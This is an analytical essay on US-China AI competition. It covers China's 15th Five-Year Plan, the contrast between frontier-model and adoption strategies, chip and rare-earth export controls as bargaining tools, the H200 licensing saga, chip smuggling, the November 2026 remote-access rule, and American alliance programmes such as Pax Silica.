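China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. It was the first five-year plan since ChatGPT's release and the start of the American chip controls. Officials promised "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). They also wrote AI Plus into the plan.

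The draft plan aimed to raise core digital industries' share of GDP to 12.5 percent by 2030, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Embeds AI Across Its Entire Economy*. That share had passed 10.5 percent during the previous five years, according to the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, as translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform.

The plan's new element was a call for China to "explore pathways" towards AGI, as translated in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The plan gives no date for AGI and leaves it out of the opening summary. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing still gives priority to practical uses across the economy. China had added AGI to its research agenda, but its numerical targets were still for adoption.

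### Why the United States bets on the strongest models

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, the leading laboratories and far more private capital than China, so it is well placed to compete over who can train the best model. A company with the best model can charge high prices to customers with hard problems and spend the revenue on training the next model.

Some Americans expect much more from a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that progress would no longer depend on how fast people can think. The leader's better AI would then improve itself faster than the follower's, and the gap would keep growing. The leader could use its AI to invent weapons and run factories until no rival could resist it.

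If two countries' AI doubles in capability every year and one country is six months ahead, the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. But if AI speeds up its own development, the first doubling might take twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. After a year, the leader's AI is still only about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. After a little over 23 months, it has doubled five times and is 32 times as capable as it was at the start. The follower's AI, still six months behind, has reached less than four times that starting level, so the leader's is now more than eight times as capable.

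This calculation ignores, among other things, that the follower might steal the leader's methods or distil its models, and that research might slow down for lack of chips, electricity or time to run experiments. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published one sceptic's argument that Chinese laboratories would probably be close behind an American superintelligence, and that the United States had also failed to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. A lead would have to be decisive almost immediately to overcome this objection. The bet is easier to defend as a way to make money and keep options open than as a plan to win permanently.

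### Why China bets on adoption

China is short of advanced chips, but it has plenty of factories and engineers and can build power stations quickly. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that a strategy based on adoption fits these strengths. Relying entirely on ever larger training runs would not make sense for Chinese laboratories. Zhipu, one of the best known, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

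Adoption also addresses problems that worry Beijing more than AGI does. The Five-Year Plan lists weak consumer demand, an ageing population and pressure on jobs and incomes. Robots could do some of the work that a shrinking labour force leaves undone, though they could also increase the pressure on jobs.

Many Chinese scientists hope that robots will also lead to better AI. American laboratories mostly expect AI to improve itself by writing code and running experiments on computers. Qian writes that prominent researchers in China instead think human-level intelligence has to learn by acting in the physical world. Local governments have paid for "boot camps" in which hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks and record data that can't be collected from the internet. The theory may be right, but it is also convenient for a country with many factories and few chips, and Qian suspects that the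 chip shortage helped make it popular.

But adoption does not solve China's chip problem. A company trains a model once but has to run it every time someone uses it. If hundreds of millions of people come to rely on AI agents, as the State Council hopes, China will need an enormous amount of compute.

### Why a follower gives its models away

Free open-weight models look like a strange choice for companies with investors to satisfy. But a follower may have little to lose.

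Suppose a customer would pay up to $10 for a certain amount of work by the leader's model and up to $8 for the same work by the follower's, and running either model costs $1. If both companies sell access, they undercut each other until the follower charges $1 and the leader just under $3. The customer then gains $7 from the follower's model and slightly more than $7 from the leader's, so they choose the leader's and the follower earns nothing. The follower therefore gives up no profit by publishing its model instead, which lets anyone run it for $1. The leader still cannot charge more than about $3, whereas without a rival it could charge almost $10.

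The follower can then make money from whatever people need alongside the model. Alibaba rents out computing power, and other Chinese companies sell phones, cars and robots, all of which become more attractive if good AI is free. Outside programmers find faults in the model and build tools for it. Foreign companies that would never send their data to China can run the model on their own machines, which also spares the developer's scarce chips.

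These advantages shrink as the follower catches up. If the customer in the example comes to value the follower's model at $11, the follower can charge up to $2 and make $1 in profit. Publishing the model would let anyone offer it at cost and wipe out that profit. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its top model of September 2025. It did the same in November 2026 with Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A company can combine both approaches by giving away its smaller models to attract users and selling access to its best one.

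The Chinese government could also end free releases. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after China's main AI conference, says that laboratory leaders reported no official pressure to close their models. But there were public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. A government that comes to see a model as a military asset will not want to give it to its rival, even if doing so is good for business.

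### Does adoption decide who leads?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks countries rise more by adopting technologies with uses across the whole economy than by the commonly cited route of dominating the most innovative new industries and collecting the profits. These technologies take decades to spread, and the country where the most companies learn to use them well gains the most. That requires large numbers of competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

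Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, and its companies dominated the new trade in synthetic dyes. Yet the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes much of this to machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American manufacturers used these tools to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and standard sizes for screws and other parts made it easier to use one industry's methods in another.

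America's rise has other possible explanations, such as a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources, and Ding's three industrial revolutions are a small sample. The bigger difficulty is that AI might come to improve itself very quickly, which machine tools did not do. If so, the country that gets there first may not have to wait decades for its factories to catch up. The past is a better guide if AI spreads like electricity.

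Even then, the theory does not predict a Chinese victory. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than its research record suggests. The AI Plus targets may be a response to that weakness.

### How opposed are the two strategies?

The American plan includes a policy for adoption. It describes slow uptake, especially in large, established organisations such as hospitals, as the main obstacle to getting the most out of AI, and calls for a "try-first" culture. It proposes places where companies can test AI under lighter rules, and access to frontier language models for every federal employee whose work would benefit. It also calls for regular comparisons of how far American and rival armed forces have adopted AI.

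Some of Trump's advisers do not believe in the dominance doctrine. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the administration's AI chief, took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology. On this view, the United States needs customers abroad more than it needs to build AGI first. Companies are making the largest American bet on frontier AI, spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

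Chinese companies are also more interested in the frontier than their government's documents suggest. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the large companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, have declared AGI a goal. MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai announced a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian points out that American companies would call such work a step towards self-improving AI, though the Chinese researchers did not use the phrase.

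Both countries mix markets with state direction, so the contrast between a free market and a planned economy is also too simple. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. The government's Action Plan includes agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to companies' computing power in a national emergency. The Chinese state steers more money, and the state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics. But Beijing has not brought the country's computing power under central control, and in April 2025 it passed a law to strengthen the rights of private companies.

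The two strategies therefore differ mostly in emphasis. Both governments want strong models and widespread use, and each has put the most effort into what it can do best. Either could change course if its circumstances changed. China, for example, would have much less reason to hold back from the frontier if it had enough chips.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first its top recommendation. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence behind the recommendation threadbare.

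Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the fullest case against the idea of a US-China race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that the story of a race for global dominance comes almost entirely from the West and does not match what China says or does. He thinks the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that there was no sign of large state investment in a crash programme.

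Researchers at CSET have concluded the opposite. *Wuhan’s AI Development* states that DeepSeek's success confirms a race to AGI, and that the Chinese government shares DeepSeek's aim. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes general AI as a key strategic goal of research in both countries.

Part of this disagreement is about how to translate one term. The newsletter High Capacity notes that the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may only mean a model that is good at many things. This ambiguity was a strong reason not to read too much into older documents. It is a weaker reason for the Five-Year Plan, which, as Qian observes, treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate subjects. The idea of AGI has also reached China's top leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that act in the physical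 world and adapt to it, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping.

Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits the evidence best. There is good evidence that some Chinese laboratories are trying to build AGI, but little that the government has made it an urgent national goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the state's public position, but his claim seems too strong if "China" includes its companies. A secret programme would be hard to rule out from published plans, but it would need a great many chips, which China does not have to spare.

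His deeper worry is that the story could come true. In the trust game, each side races if it expects the other to. If American officials speed up because they wrongly believe China is racing, Chinese officials will have more reason to speed up too. Rendall and colleagues share this fear and add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls.

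### The race as an argument against regulation

American technology companies have been warning about China since long before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. OpenAI's proposals for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

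Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow companies down, and if the added speed helps national security more than the rules would have. He rejects all three assumptions. He says a lead does not last, since the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, and that companies that skip safeguards make it easier for anyone to launch cyberattacks or design biological weapons, and harder for people to keep control of AGI.

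The figures behind his first point come from a ranking based on users' votes for chatbot answers, which may miss differences in harder work. If the gap is that small, the point could also support the other side, because politicians may fear that the country will lose its lead after even a short delay. The claim that regulation helps innovation rests largely on studies of environmental rules, and AI changes much faster than car engines. His argument about security is stronger, because a company that releases a dangerous capability without testing it puts its own country at risk too, wherever its competitors are.

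Invoking China has not always prevented regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that supporters called necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used for risky purposes. A year later he signed a lighter law that requires leading developers to publish their safety plans.

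The companies' motives do not settle whether their warnings are true, just as they did not settle whether Amodei's defence of chip controls was right. The critics also have connections to one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote a paper with Transformer's editor and the writer of its article, so their work does not independently confirm his.

Abiri's claim that deregulation is mutual is the least secure part of his case, because China still regulates chatbots more heavily than the United States does. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to make every generative AI service get a licence in advance, which he takes as a sign that Beijing also puts speed first. But they kept compulsory security assessments, algorithm registration and strict limits on political content.

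Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric makes it harder to argue for caution in China. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. One Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

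## April 2025 to November 2026: chips and rare earths as bargaining tools

From 2022 until early 2025, the US kept tightening its limits on AI chips for China. In the twenty months after April 2025, it banned a chip, allowed its sale again and then licensed a much better one. China cut its exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in the strongest magnets, and then partly restored them. Both governments still described these controls as national security measures, but they also traded them for other things.

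### The H20 and the magnets

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. China replied with its own tariffs and, on 4 April, began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. On 9 April the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, the chip it had designed for China after the 2023 rules. The department said the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on chips and materials it could no longer use.

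The Chinese measure did damage sooner than the American one because carmakers keep little stock of rare-earth magnets, which are in many of the dozens of small motors in a car. In May Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. The American government responded by stopping sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. At talks in London in June the two sides agreed to undo most of these restrictions, and in July Nvidia said the American government had promised it licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was part of the deal on magnets.

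Beijing could conclude that American chip controls were negotiable after all, and that magnets gave it bargaining power. Washington had learned how quickly a shortage of a cheap part could stop an American factory.

In August Trump added a condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the newly licensed chips in China. This was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging for export licences. It also weakened the security argument for restricting the chips, since giving the Treasury a share of the sale doesn't make a chip that helps China's armed forces less dangerous.

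### Beijing discourages the purchases

Lutnick had said on television that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a hidden way to track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied this, but the suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had recently proposed a law that would make exported chips report their location.

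Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September they told the largest ones to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

This surprised Washington, since American policy was based on the assumption that China would buy whatever the United States allowed. Beijing had a practical reason to refuse, because every order for Nvidia is one that Huawei doesn't get, and it keeps Chinese programmers working in Nvidia's CUDA software. Refusing also made the H20 nearly worthless to the Americans as a concession.

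### October 2025 and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist of foreign companies to any business at least half owned by a company on the list. The change affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries at once.

China's commerce ministry answered on 9 October with far broader rules on rare earths. It added five more metals to the licence list and claimed authority over goods made abroad. From December, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare-earth materials made up 0.1 percent or more of its value. A $200 million chipmaking machine would reach that limit if it contained $200,000 worth of these materials. The ministry would consider applications case by case if the materials were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI with possible military uses.

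The Chinese rules closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which China had long condemned as an abuse, and they targeted the same advanced chips.

Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 percent, then met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, where they agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year and promised to buy soybeans, while the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year and cut some tariffs. China's April licensing requirements stayed in force, though it promised to grant licences more freely. In mid-November 2026, just after the year was up, Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, still described a "fragile truce on trade".

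The United States had suspended a national-security control in return for rare earths, something it had always said it would not do. Beijing learned that its threat worked, and it also saw how strongly foreign governments reacted to a rule that could have stopped factories in Europe and Japan as well as the United States.

### How long substitution takes

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and makes an even larger share of the magnets made from them. The ores are fairly common, but separating the metals is difficult and dirty, and few companies outside China still know how to do it. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product. The company's large new magnet factory is due to open in 2028. Japan's experience suggests that fully ending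 dependence on China takes much longer. China cut Japan's supply during a dispute in 2010, and more than a decade later Japan still bought about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent.

China faces a similar wait for chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produces extreme ultraviolet light. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

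Each country can therefore do serious damage within months to a rival that would need years to find another supplier, which gives both a reason to hold back. A magnet shortage closes car factories and delays fighter jets within weeks, while a chip shortage slows AI development gradually and is harder for voters to see. This difference helps explain why Washington made concessions twice in 2025.

The restraint may not last, because each country is looking for substitutes for the other's exports. Whichever finds them first could cut off the other without fearing retaliation. If China learned to make advanced chips while American companies still relied on Chinese magnets, the truce would lose much of its value to Beijing.

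### The H200

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Under the Commerce Department's formula it scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score and more than three times the limit that had applied since 2022. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 export applications case by case. By then the government was taking its share of the proceeds as a 25 percent tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to import them into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them to China, as Reuters explains in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Taxing the chips as imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

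By May Washington had approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Beijing caused the delay. ByteDance and Tencent eventually received some chips, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

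About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people cited by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At 700 watts each, they would need 420 megawatts to run, not counting cooling. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which is equivalent to about 80,000 chips at $30,000 apiece. That number is much closer to the deliveries than to the stockpile, so the 600,000 may include many chips that Nvidia does not yet count as sold.

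Chinese companies wanted far more Nvidia chips than they got. A server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export, worth over $35 billion at list price.

Beijing compromised by rationing Nvidia's H200 chips. In July, according to The Information, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of them to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should run finished models on Chinese processors where possible. Chinese chips are furthest behind in training, while demand is growing fastest for chips to run models. The policy therefore gives the laboratories some of the training chips they need and reserves the larger market for Huawei.

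On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China and had no plans to resume, but she did not explain why. The United States had made its most valuable legal concession on chips and received little for it in either tariffs or Chinese dependence.

### How far China's chipmakers have come

Nvidia supplied 55 percent of the roughly 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to the research firm IDC, and Chinese companies supplied about 41 percent. Huawei shipped about 800,000, roughly half of the Chinese companies' total, and Alibaba's chip business ranked second among them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, but he was describing new sales of its advanced chips.

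These figures count all chips equally, regardless of performance, so they make the Chinese companies look closer than they are. Huawei's main product of 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for an H200, and its memory is about a third slower. Huawei compensates by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and does more arithmetic than Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but it uses nearly four times as much electricity, according to SemiAnalysis. China can supply that electricity more easily than most countries because it builds power stations quickly.

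Huawei's bigger problem is how many chips it can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. It shipped about four times as many, partly because it had stockpiled chips that TSMC had made for a front company. That was a failure of enforcement, and Huawei can't easily repeat it. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. It also has to find enough high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2 percent in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster.

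### Smuggling and Megaspeed

High prices attract smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that is roughly right, China received more advanced Nvidia chips from smugglers in 2024 than it had under the H200 licences by autumn 2026. Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

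The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres and rents out their computing power to Chinese companies. Its deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion, according to reports cited in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Renting was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But American investigators suspect that Megaspeed also sent some of the chips to China, which would be a crime. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia then went elsewhere.

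The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, still complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been too slow to restrict the sales. Tang reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, officials were using enforcement of the controls, as well as the controls themselves, as a bargaining tool.

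### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The administration issued a rule against renting AI chips in overseas data centres to China on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. The Commerce Department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never before seen the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue a rule it had not written.

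The text, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes three main changes:

1. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres and exporters must find out who their customers are and who owns them.
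2. Sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, because of the risk that the chips will move on to China. American companies' data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
3. Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a foreign designer is not a restricted AI chip. This is meant to prevent another case like Huawei's use of a front company at TSMC.

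A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million on the Bureau's scale, totalled across a data centre and any others linked to it, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3, with 2,048 chips of the same score, would have needed a licence. But 760 of those chips could have done the same training in about five months instead of two, so the limit would slow a training run of that size without preventing it. The limit matters much more for frontier models, which now take far more computing power.

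Under its text, the rule took effect on publication, 19 November. Data centres that already provide a significant volume to Chinese companies and want to continue have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, and some shipments that were already on their way have 30 days. Press reports disagreed about the timing. The Associated Press wrote that the rule took effect at once, while Johnson wrote that companies with pending chip sales had 90 days to get licences.

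The rule has obvious weaknesses. It exempts the recommendation systems that choose videos and products, and American officials will find it hard to tell from outside whether a cluster in Malaysia is ranking videos or training a language model. A Chinese company might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. That would not help much with a single large training run, which needs fast links between chips, but it would be enough to run finished models.

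The Bureau will decide on remote-access licences case by case instead of normally refusing them, so the rule also gives Washington something new to bargain with. It formally abolishes the three tiers of January 2025. The administration had withdrawn them because they offended countries in the middle tier, but it is now restricting five of those countries again by requiring licences.

### Slowing a rival or paying for one

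Supporters of chip controls argue that computing power limits what Chinese laboratories can train. Opponents reply that the controls give China's chipmakers a protected market and the revenue to catch up. Huang, whose company would gain billions from freer sales, has long agreed with the opponents, and in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

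Prices are good evidence that the US controls are having an effect. Nobody would pay three times as much for a smuggled H200 server if Huawei's were as good and as easy to get. Beijing in effect conceded this when it let companies import H200s for training. But the high price in 2026 reflects both governments' restrictions, because hundreds of thousands of legal chips were sitting in Hong Kong.

Chinese chipmakers have also benefited. Their market share rose from very little in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that had lost money for years, made a profit in the first half of 2025 as its revenue grew more than fortyfold. Some of that money goes into better chips. Every company that rewrites its software for Chinese processors also makes the next one less dependent on CUDA.

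When Washington lifted its bans on Nvidia's H20 and H200, Beijing kept Chinese customers from going back to Nvidia. This weakens the opponents' case, because it suggests that American bans were not all that protected Chinese chipmakers. Beijing would probably do the same if Washington allowed sales of a better chip. The bans may have convinced Chinese leaders that they needed their own chip industry, but lifting them has not changed their minds. More sales would help Chinese laboratories train models now and would do little to stop Huawei.

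The dilemma is less severe for the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory than for the ban on finished chips. Huawei already has more buyers than chips to sell, so extra revenue is of limited use to it until SMIC can produce more. As long as SMIC lacks the best machines, China has trouble both training models and building an industry to replace Nvidia. These controls will weaken as Chinese toolmakers improve, and a working Chinese lithography machine in 2028 or 2030 would make the most important one ineffective. A government that expects AI's decisive years to come before then will consider the delay well worthwhile, while one that expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to worry about the industry that the controls are helping to create.

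## 2025 and 2026: allies, customers and technical standards

Both governments want other countries to build on their technology. The United States sells scarce chips and complete AI systems, and decides who may buy them. China gives models away and offers governments seats in a new international organisation. The rivalry could become more dangerous if countries split into two tight camps, as Wayman's study of past wars suggests, but so far many countries have tried to deal with both sides.

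### The American export programme

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, which combine chips, data tools, models, security software and applications. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce office in charge, wants the world's next AI infrastructure to be built on American technology and standards. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Simpson Thacher.

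Companies apply as consortia. American diplomats offer the chosen packages to foreign buyers from a "menu" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The government also reviews the chosen consortia's export licences faster and gives them priority when it refers projects for federal financing. The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI since September 2026.

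The program's start was slow and at times confused, as Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported. Applications opened on 1 April 2026, and the Commerce Department received 78 proposals, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, almost sixteen months after Trump's order. Only 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead these consortia. Selection brings government support but no export contract, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

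Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the government will approve only deals that companies would have made anyway. Microsoft, for example, can sell cloud services in Germany without diplomatic help. The programme would make more difference in a country that can't afford an American data centre without a loan and would otherwise buy from Huawei. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for support for a single deal and supply only the layers the customer needs. That should suit buyers who already have a data centre but want models or security software for it.

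### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, in December 2025. Its members' concerns include critical minerals, energy, chip factories and shipping. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who runs it, told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that American-led systems should become "the global default".

Seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026, and India in February (ANI, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June (Evertiq, *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate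 statement on access to AI (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026).

Signing requires little of a government. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the initiative non-binding and unfocused, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. CEPA, another Washington think tank, finds the criteria for joining unclear and doubts that a government with an "America First" policy can reassure partners that they will benefit too.

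On 15 November 2026, a smaller group of ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which provides a common way to identify sensitive technologies and infrastructure and commits the signatories to protect them together, as The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) reports. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, did not sign. The agreement is much weaker without them because they control the narrowest choke points in sensitive technology, although the United States has other ways to influence both.

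Singapore signed on to Pax Silica, and the next day the Commerce Department singled it out, along with four other countries, in its remote-access rule. Evidently, a country can join Pax Silica without gaining the trust that the January 2025 tiers were meant to measure.

So far the grouping has produced more declarations than projects. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, which would start in Panama and could help catch chip smugglers. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that the department had spent any of the $250 million or chosen anyone to build the Panama system. Bean lists a training initiative with Stanford University and a proposed 40,000-acre industrial park in the Philippines, for which companies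 had not yet signed final agreements.

China's official reaction was hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the ten governments of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The group is exclusive, but China helped to create it by restricting its rare-earth exports.

*Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that the alliance creates a hierarchy among America's own partners. It also argues that the United States treats chips differently by generation, guarding the newest and selling older ones widely. Nvidia can then use revenue from the older chips to develop the next generation and stay about eighteen months ahead of China.

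### The Gulf data centres

The Gulf states want to sell computing power as they now sell oil. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the first data centre there, with a capacity of 1 gigawatt, as part of the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, is building it with American partners. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company.

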